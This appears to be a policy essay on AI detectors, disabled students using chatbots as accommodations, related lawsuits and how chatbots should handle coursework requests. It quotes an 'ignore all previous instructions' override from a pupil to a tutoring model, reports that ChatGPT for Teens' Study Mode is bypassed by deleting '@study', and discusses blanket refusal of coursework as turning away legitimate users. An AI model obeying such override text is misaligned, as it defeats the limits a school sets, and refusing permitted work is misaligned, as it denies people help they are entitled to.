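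The mathematics is sound, but Garland chose the 10% for illustration and nobody has measured it. By the same formula, if a detector that catches 80% of AI text wrongly flags only 0.3% of essays, then at most 0.4% of the writers can be that close to AI text. The limit probably matters little for students who write without AI, but it matters a great deal for students who are allowed to have a chatbot reword their drafts, because the permitted help moves their writing close to AI text.

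### A class of 200

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, somewhat above the recent results, and 200 students write an essay without any AI. The detector will wrongly flag about two of them. If the same students write eight essays a year, it will make about 16 false flags.

A more realistic class contains several kinds of student. In the British survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 12% of undergraduates had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work. Assume that 24 students in the class have a chatbot write the essay, that ten have permission to get their dictated drafts reworded, and that the rest write unaided. With Pangram's results on the abstracts and the same 1%, the flags would be:

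| Students | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a chatbot write the essay | 24 | 97% | 23 |
| Had a chatbot reword their own draft, with permission | 10 | 64% to 80% | 6 to 8 |
| Wrote every sentence themselves | 166 | 1% | About 2 |

More than a quarter of the flagged students would have followed the rules, and most of those would have a disability letter. If the 24 students who broke the rules had all used a humaniser, the detector would catch at most one of them, and nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. Rates may differ between student essays and research abstracts, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Better detectors wrongly flag fewer students who write unaided, so most of the wrongly accused could now be students using an accommodation.

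Checking a student's other work helps identify false flags on unaided writing, but not flags caused by permitted AI rewording. In 2022, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays and 1.4% of applicants. Each applicant wrote about five essays, so the false flags must mostly have fallen on different people. A student who writes unaided is therefore unlikely to be wrongly flagged twice, but one whose accommodation letter allows AI rewording may be flagged on every essay.

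### The Michigan case

Instructors also accuse students without using a detector. In *Doe v. Regents of the University of Michigan*, a student who denies using AI says that instructors took the effects of her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder for signs that she had used it. According to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, the course was Great Books 191.

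This is her account, as The Independent describes it. In November 2025 an instructor reported her for misconduct because he was "immediately suspicious" of her style. He had posted publicly that grading had made him "paranoid". She gave the university medical documents, and her clinicians warned that her conditions could produce a formal tone, careful structure and consistent style. The university overruled her evidence, let the instructor keep grading her work, and made no adjustments to the disciplinary process. She also says that the accusation relied on "AI comparison" texts generated from her own outlines.

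If that is true, the comparison was poor evidence. A chatbot given a student's outline will make the student's points in the same order, so its output will resemble the essay whether or not the student wrote the essay herself. A formal, well-organised style is also weak evidence, because many students try to write that way. But neither point shows that she didn't use AI.

The court has decided much less. The student sued on 9 February 2026 under the Rehabilitation Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and constitutional due process. On 28 July, Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let her sue anonymously. In parts of the ruling published by the magazine Reason, Michelson recounts that the university put the student on disciplinary probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. WDIV's *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI* (2026) adds that she received a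 "No record" grade and complained to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights.

Michelson found the student's fears for her reputation too speculative, and held that her mental health and accommodations were not matters of "utmost intimacy", the test the student had tried to meet. Michelson did not rule on whether the student used AI or whether the university discriminated. No later ruling is known as of December 2026. Other disabled students who challenge an accusation in federal court will usually have to attach their names to both the accusation and their diagnosis.

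Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. This accuracy is good enough to justify asking the student about the essay, but not a penalty.

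### The federal guidance on discriminatory AI

In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which explained how schools and universities might break discrimination law by using AI. The department has since marked the guidance "formally rescinded" and keeps it online for historical purposes.

One example in the Office for Civil Rights' guidance resembles the detector problem. Exam-monitoring software tracks a student's eyes and flags her as a possible cheat because a vision impairment affects how her eyes move. Her university threatens to expel her if it happens again and ignores her request to take tests without the software. The office said it would have reason to investigate such a case. Special Education Action's *Office for Civil Rights Issues Guidance to Ensure Artificial Intelligence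 is Used* reproduces the disability examples and notes that none deals with students who use AI as an accommodation.

Withdrawing the guidance didn't change the law. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Offline Doesn't Mean Off the Books* explains that such documents interpret laws that remain in effect, and that judges may still find the interpretation persuasive. A student with the same vision impairment could still bring a claim under Section 504 or the ADA, but she has lost a published example to show the university before doing so.

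### Drafts, disclosure and conversations

Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. They didn't test any of these kinds of evidence, and no known study has measured how often markers reach the wrong conclusion from them. The comparison below is therefore based on reasoning about how each kind works.

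| Evidence | Accuracy | Burden | Risk for disabled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and edit histories | Good for rewording, poor for a borrowed argument that the student retyped | Low for the student if the software saves versions; slow for staff to read | Dictation and irregular working hours can look suspicious |
| Disclosure statement | Depends on honesty and on clear questions | Low for everyone | Can reveal a disability and lower the mark |
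| Follow-up conversation | Good for understanding, poor for who wrote or ordered the text | About fifteen minutes per student, plus any adjustments | Hard for students with anxiety, a stammer or slow processing |

Edit histories are most useful for the dyslexic student in the opening example. One saved version contains the dictated argument and the next the reworded text, so a marker can check that the claims and the links between them are the same. A record of what the student asked the chatbot would be better, and British exam boards already require pupils to keep one when they use AI as a source. But the classmate who rewrote a chatbot's answer by hand would have a history of steady typing that looks innocent.

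An unusual editing history can have an innocent explanation. Dictated text appears several sentences at a time, much as pasted text does. A student with chronic pain may compose on a phone and transfer the text all at once, and a student with ADHD may write most of the essay in a single night. The history can also show when a student was awake, ill or unable to work, which is more than a lecturer needs to know. Universities could reduce that risk by asking for a history only when there is a specific doubt, and by having the disability office look at it first.

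Disclosure statements take the least effort but depend on students knowing what to declare. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (Dagtekin and Erkalkan, 2026) reviewed 16 texts and concluded that students who don't declare AI use are sometimes confused about what counts. A dyslexic student may not think of a spelling tool as AI, or may not know that it has started rewriting sentences. A form with a box for each of the eight kinds of help would be clearer than one that asks "Did you use AI?"

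Students who admit to using AI may also get lower marks for it. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. A marker who reads "a chatbot reworded this draft" may do the same, even if a disability letter allowed it. The form could go to the course administrator, who would tell the marker only if the student had used help that affects the marks.

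A conversation is the only one of the three that tests what the student understands, but it can't show how the text was produced. It can also make innocent students look guilty if they freeze when accused of cheating. The Michigan complaint says that the student's conditions make live verbal defence, rapid processing and adversarial questioning difficult for her. The laboratory interviews were similarly difficult for Natasha Abrahart. Written questions and the other adjustments suggested for the redesigned history essay would help, and so would replacing the accuser with a neutral member of staff.

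Conversations are fairer when the whole class has them, because being called in then doesn't imply suspicion, and staff can arrange adjustments beforehand. Interviewing all 200 students would take about fifty hours. Interviewing only the thirty or so whom the detector flagged would take about eight, but up to ten of them would be students who had kept to the rules, most of them disabled. A department that doesn't have fifty hours could pick some students at random, so that those with a disability letter make up less of the group.

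If a student's accommodation letter allows a chatbot to reword their writing, it would be better to agree on what counts as evidence before the essay is written than after an accusation. The letter could ask the student to save the dictated draft and the chatbot's reply, and state that these are enough evidence if an AI detector flags the essay. The university should make sure the student's software saves both files automatically, since some students with ADHD find it difficult to remember to keep records.

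## What AI models and the companies that deploy them should do

A university can ask a dyslexic student to save both the dictated draft and the chatbot's rewording, but the chatbot usually has no information about that arrangement. If someone pastes in 900 dictated words about serfdom and asks for clearer sentences, the chatbot has no marking criteria, course policy on AI or disability letter. The writer could be a first-year student with permission to use AI, one without it, or a retired teacher writing for a village newsletter. Wording such as "Answer two questions. Each carries 25 marks" suggests an exam, but students also revise from past papers. The user can supply the missing facts, but the chatbot can't check them.

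### Help with anything, refuse, or ask

A company could train its model to follow one of three policies, each of which leads to different mistakes. The model could help with anything, refuse whatever looks like coursework, or ask what skill the assignment measures and then offer help that leaves that part of the work to the student.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to turn their notes on serfdom into an outline. Forty are students whose lecturer is grading how they order the argument and hasn't allowed this help. The other 60 are revising, taking a course that permits outlines, or preparing a lesson. Suppose also that nine in ten of the students the chatbot refuses get their outline from another chatbot. If asked about the assignment, ten of the 40 describe it honestly and accept narrower help.

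| Policy | Students who get the assessed work done for them | People refused legitimate help |
|---|---|---|
| Help with anything | 40 | 0 |
| Refuse whatever looks like coursework | 36, all from another chatbot | 60 |
| Ask first | 30 | 0, but they have to answer a question |

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that nine in ten students who are refused help with cheating would use another chatbot. If they had no other chatbot, as in a supervised exam, refusing would prevent all 40 cases. On the open internet, it prevents four and turns away 60 people who had done nothing wrong. Disabled students would probably be over-represented among the 60, because the help they need most, such as rewording a dictated draft, looks much like having an essay written.

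A student who selects letters with an eye tracker may need a minute to answer a chatbot's question that takes a classmate five seconds. The chatbot should therefore ask only when the answer would change its reply, ask once, and offer some help in the same message. It will often need to ask before outlining, summarising or translating, but rarely before reading a draft aloud or fixing its spelling.

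The main weakness of asking is that a student who lies gets more help than one who tells the truth. A chatbot can't remove that advantage, but giving honest students useful help can keep it small.

### Proof of a disability

Requiring students to prove a disability before a chatbot helps them outline or reword wouldn't work, because the chatbot can't phone the disability office and anyone can produce a convincing letter with another chatbot. Even a genuine letter shows only that a student has, for example, dyslexia and what one university has approved. It doesn't show whether this particular essay gives marks for the order of the argument, and so whether an outline would do the assessed work for the student.

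Demanding proof of a disability would also be intrusive. According to the Educating All Learners Alliance, schools generally need written permission to release student records under FERPA, the US law on those records. That law restricts the school, but a sixteen-year-old who uploads the same record to a chatbot gives a company a diagnosis it has no use for. Students who have never been assessed for a disability would get no help, and neither would the classmate with the Polish notes.

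Inferring a disability from how someone writes would be worse. OpenAI already estimates whether its users are under 18. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that when the company is unsure, it applies the teenage version and lets adults verify their age. Even age is hard to infer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that when testers at a children's safety organisation registered as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13, their accounts never switched to the teenage version. Age at least determines which of OpenAI's rules apply, whereas guessing from misspellings that someone is dyslexic wouldn't give the chatbot any information about the essay.

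If a student mentions dyslexia unprompted, the chatbot should accept this and adapt. It can write shorter paragraphs, offer to read the text back, and correct the student's spelling without comment.

### What the developers have published

The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer (a business or school that builds a product on the model), then instructions from the user.

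In one of its examples, a developer has set up the model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and told it to give hints but not the solution. The pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve a homework problem about the dimensions of a garden. The model should go on tutoring by asking the pupil how they might turn the description into an equation.

A school can therefore set a limit that outranks a pupil's request, including a request for an accommodation. If the school tells a chatbot not to reword pupils' work, the chatbot is supposed to follow that instruction even when a dyslexic pupil types "my plan lets me use AI to reword my work", so the school has to put the accommodation into its own instructions.

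When a school has given no instructions, OpenAI's general rules come closest to having the model ask first. If a request is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. It may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision. It must not act as an "enforcer of laws or morality", so it must not report a student to a university. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality very broadly. Refusing all help with coursework would be similar, because it would impose the strictest lecturer's rule on every course.

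OpenAI steers teenagers more firmly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, launched in August 2026, with these features for schoolwork:

- Study Mode asks guiding questions and works through a problem in steps.
- Homework reminders appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and redirect them to Study Mode.
- Study Hours are times, chosen by the teenager or a parent, when Study Mode is on by default.

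Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026 it announced in "Claude's new constitution" that it had replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Claude presumably uses its own judgment on ordinary requests for help with an essay. Anthropic also offers a learning mode, and Google offers Guided Learning in its Gemini chatbot. Like Study Mode, both guide students with questions instead of giving them the answer.

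Tutoring modes suit a student who doesn't yet understand why serfdom declined, but not one who has dictated a complete argument and needs it turned into readable sentences. More questions about the Black Death give that student extra work without helping with the writing. OpenAI doesn't explain how its homework reminder treats a pupil whose disability plan allows the help. A company that wants to support accommodations needs a second restricted mode that edits freely but adds no ideas.

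### Do the modes hold?

The largest test of ChatGPT for Teens so far found that its study features are easy to bypass. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. A new "Show me the answer" option lets a teenager skip Study Mode's tutoring, and deleting the prefix "@study" ends a parent's Study Hours. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", mainly because of how it handled self-harm and other crises, so the rating is weak evidence about homework help. The institute gets part of its funding from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates.

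Two journalists report that the new version still does homework. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) is one account, but Fowler works with the institute and describes the same test. The other is Brian X. Chen's column in The Star, *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026). None of these tests measured how often the homework reminder fails to appear when it should, or how often it interrupts a pupil who is doing their own work. The second error matters more for disabled pupils.

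A chatbot can also stop following a restriction during a conversation. An eleventh-grader in Alabama told Weldon (2026), in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, that ChatGPT drifted away from the way she had asked it to teach her in long chats. This is one student's experience, but a dyslexic student could have the same problem if a chatbot told to fix only the wording of an essay began adding its own reasons after the twentieth paragraph.

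A developer's published rules don't guarantee how its models will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published specifications and found significant gaps. Newer models may follow their rules better, but a school should test an AI mode on its own assignments before writing it into a student's accommodation plan.

### Agents that can do the coursework

An agent is AI software that carries out a task by itself, such as by opening web pages, filling in forms and sending messages. A student could have one log in to the course site, answer the weekly quiz on medieval England and post a comment on the discussion board. A student using an ordinary chatbot at least has to copy the answer across, whereas an agent can submit work the student has never read.

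Agents are also useful assistive technology. A student with a tremor, or a blind student on a badly built course site, could have an agent find the right page, attach the finished essay and press "submit". Blocking agents from course sites would take this help away from the students who need it most.

OpenAI requires an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and check. The agent should also avoid actions that are hard to undo. An agent that follows these rules would probably ask before handing in an essay. But the lecturer isn't part of the agreement, so a student who authorises the agent to answer the quiz has met the requirement.

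A lecturer can't easily set rules for an AI agent by posting a notice. OpenAI's models treat text on a web page as information, not instructions, because otherwise any malicious page could take control of an agent. So an agent isn't bound by the words "AI agents must not answer these questions" at the top of a quiz, although it does learn something about the task from them.

We can expect more of agents than of chatbots because an agent on a course site can often read the instructions, the number of marks and the course's AI policy. If the page shows that a quiz counts towards a grade and forbids AI, the agent should navigate, read the questions to the student and enter the student's answers, but not choose them. This is roughly what a human reader and scribe does, and the limit doesn't disadvantage a student who can't use a mouse.

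### Who is responsible for what

Each party should be responsible for what it is in a position to know. NCEO's *At a Crossroads* reports that Mia Laudato, who works on inclusive school technology at CAST, urged schools, policymakers and developers to work together on AI tools at a June 2025 forum of state officials and test companies in Denver. According to the report, she also warned that AI could change what a test assesses or mask a student's own voice.

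| Party | What it knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | What the student has typed, plus any instructions from a school | Ask when the answer matters, keep to the school's limits, and point out any meaning it had to guess |
| The developer | How the model behaves across millions of chats | Offer an editing mode that adds no ideas, test it, and publish how often it fails |
| The school or university | Which accommodations it has approved | Switch on the right functions and keep the diagnosis private |
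| The teacher | What the assignment measures | State it, and list the help that the whole class may use |
| The student | What they have done and what they need | Describe the task truthfully and keep to the agreed help |

This division of responsibility fails if one party leaves its job to another. If a teacher never states what an essay measures, the model has to infer it, and a company's promise to "support learning" can't make up for that. At the Denver forum, officials complained that many general education teachers leave accommodations to other staff, and that people who write policies often don't understand how students use the technology. The Educating All Learners Alliance cites a 2024 survey in which only 22% of teachers had received formal training on AI risks and data privacy.

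Students shouldn't be held responsible for things they can't control. If an update makes a spelling tool start rewriting sentences, the university that recommended the tool should notice before students do. A student's duty is to report the change once they notice it.

### The settings a school needs

A school that provides a chatbot should be able to switch each function on or off for each student and each assignment. One setting for the whole school can't work, because letting the chatbot write an outline can be harmless for a chemistry report but replace the work being assessed in a history essay.

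| Setting | On the serfdom essay | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Functions for the whole class | Reading aloud, dictation and spelling correction are on, and outlining is off | Students having to disclose a disability to get ordinary help |
| Extra functions for one student | The coordinator turns on rewording for the dyslexic student until the essay is due | The student having to persuade the chatbot |
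| One screen for everyone | Rewording appears as an ordinary menu item, with no "accommodation" label | Classmates working out who has a disability |
| Logs that the student can open | The dictated text, the reworded text and the function used | Accusations that the student can't answer |

The instructions to the chatbot need only list the functions the student may use, such as "This student may use rewording." Adding "because of dyslexia" would put a diagnosis on a company's servers for no benefit. The lecturer often doesn't need to know the diagnosis either.

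The school should use software to enforce the limits wherever it can. A menu without an outline button is more reliable than a chatbot told not to write outlines, especially if chatbots follow instructions less reliably in long chats. For supervised exams, the limited-function tools that exam boards already use are safer still.

Logs carry the same privacy risk as edit histories. The student should be able to see everything that staff can see, including who has opened the log and when. The school should delete the logs after the deadline for appeals.

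The coordinator's settings can conflict with the lecturer's. Suppose the coordinator has approved outlining for a student with ADHD, but the lecturer is assessing the order of the argument and has switched outlining off. It would be better for the software to alert both people when the lecturer sets the assignment, so that they can agree on a substitute, such as a program that turns the student's own diagram into an outline. If the software applied the lecturer's setting automatically, the university would have refused an accommodation without anybody considering an alternative, which courts have criticised universities for doing.

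Staff can also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless technology because they fear breaking a rule. NCEO reports that strict security rules for college readiness tests have made school staff overly worried about what they may allow. A settings page that shows what the school has approved would help with this too.

### The lawsuit over Gemini in schools

A school can adjust these settings only if the company provides them. On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are seeking only an order to "eliminate" the Gemini technology from Google's education products, not damages, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). About 80% of American classrooms use Google's Chromebook laptops.

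The dispute had grown quickly. In September, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. In November, Google announced that students using its classroom software would lose access to its search engine unless their school system also opted in to AI. A photograph in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents protesting outside a Google office in Chicago on 11 November. Three members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, accusing Google of using its dominance in search to force Guided Learning into schools.

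The plaintiffs' lawyers argue in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) that Google coerced districts by requiring them to accept AI in order to use a search engine they can hardly replace. Google replies that it gives schools control, including over access, and that it can't remove AI from its search products. The court hasn't ruled.

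For the history essay, the parents have a good point about built-in AI. A pupil who searches for "why did serfdom decline" may get a summary of the causes above the first source without asking for help. *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, an article from the California School Boards Association, reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute found in July that these features complete homework on demand. A teacher who wants pupils to weigh the sources themselves can't easily prevent this if the school can't turn the features off.

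However, the order the parents want would remove Gemini for every pupil, including any whose special-education team had decided it was the right tool. A moratorium has the same problem unless it makes exceptions. Teams write special-education plans for one pupil at a time, so a district probably can't settle all of them with a general ban. Google's condition is also all-or-nothing, and an accommodation needs something in between.

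It looks technically possible for AI companies to let school districts set access by student and by assignment, since at least one district already sets it separately for students and staff. Los Angeles turned off Google's AI Mode on students' school devices but left it on for staff, and last month it also disabled the AI summaries in students' searches. Google would have to be willing to build the finer controls, and districts would need staff to run them.

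### Three conversations about the history essay

A student sends four muddled paragraphs to an ordinary chatbot that has no instructions from a university, and writes: "I'm dyslexic and my letter lets me use AI to reword things. I dictated this. Can you make it readable?" The chatbot should reword the paragraphs right away, keep every claim in the student's order, and add a short note: "You mention the plague and then the lords leasing out land. I haven't written that one caused the other. Did you mean that?" It could also suggest that the student save the dictated version.

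The chatbot has no reason to ask for the letter, since it couldn't verify one and would give the same reply to a student who didn't mention dyslexia. The main risk in rewording is adding a causal claim the student didn't make, and the note leaves that decision to the student. If the student then asks for "a paragraph on why the revolt didn't matter much", there is nothing yet to reword. A sensible reply is "What makes you think it didn't? Give me a rough reason or a source, and I'll help you write it up."

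The second student writes "need an outline for an essay on why serfdom declined, due friday" and mentions no disability. The chatbot could reply, "Is the way you organise the argument part of the mark? If it is, or you're not sure, tell me roughly why you think serfdom declined and I'll help you put your points in order." Many disabled students never disclose their disability, so students who don't mention one shouldn't get worse help. The chatbot's question establishes whether organisation is being assessed, and a student who hasn't read the marking criteria can still get started.

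If the student replies that they are only revising and want to see a good outline, the chatbot should write one. If they reply that the outline is marked, AI is banned and they have no time left, it should decline to write the outline. It can still explain the wage controls of 1351, ask the student which cause seems strongest, or help draft an email asking for an extension. It might add that the university can arrange support for anyone who often gets stuck at this stage, without guessing why this student is stuck.

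The student has said that the lecturer will take the outline as evidence of a skill, so writing it would help mislead somebody outside the conversation. The chatbot should therefore decline, even though declining arguably goes against OpenAI's principle of respecting the user's final decision and punishes the student for being honest. A chatbot shouldn't refuse on suspicion alone, because it will often be wrong.

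The third student writes: "in an exam, 40 mins left, I get extra time for dyslexia. what does 'assess the significance of the Black Death' want me to do??" Any lecturer would answer that question about coursework, but during an exam the chatbot should reply briefly: "I can't help with a live exam, even by explaining the question. If your reader or other software isn't working, tell the invigilator now. If this is a past paper, say so and we'll go through it."

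A student's extra time may be genuine, but it isn't permission to use a chatbot. If a text reader breaks in a supervised exam, someone in the room can fix it and the chatbot can't, so the most useful reply tells the student, as briefly as possible, to ask that person. If the student is only practising, this wastes one message, and if the exam allows AI, the student can say so. The chatbot shouldn't try to report anyone, partly because it could easily be wrong about what is happening.

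### Students who open another chatbot

Students can easily avoid all of this. Laura Yeager, a school principal in Oklahoma, told Weldon that there are many AI programs and that teenagers who want to take shortcuts will find a way. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* points out that students have to choose the mode and that ordinary ChatGPT remains available. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, ask how easily a stuck teenager could get the answer in a logged-out session. Many teenagers would want to do so. In a survey of 1,017 American teenagers that Zimmermann reports in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*, seven in ten used AI for schoolwork, and 63% of those users had it supply answers.

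The objection is correct about grades. No setting in one company's chatbot can show that an unsupervised essay is the student's own, and a university that needs to know should watch the student do some of the work. Evidence that guarded tutors protect learning doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the Turkish pupils who practised with one did so in class, where the researchers decided which tool each group used. At home, students can easily switch to an open chatbot.

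The objection is weaker for students with an accommodation, because they benefit from using the restricted tool. If the dyslexic student uses the university's own chatbot, with rewording switched on and outlining off, they can use the log to defend themselves if a detector flags the essay. A student who used an open chatbot in the same way would have to rely on screenshots, which the lecturer might not accept. Universities can strengthen this incentive by paying for the tool, so that students don't have to choose between a tool that protects them and a better one.
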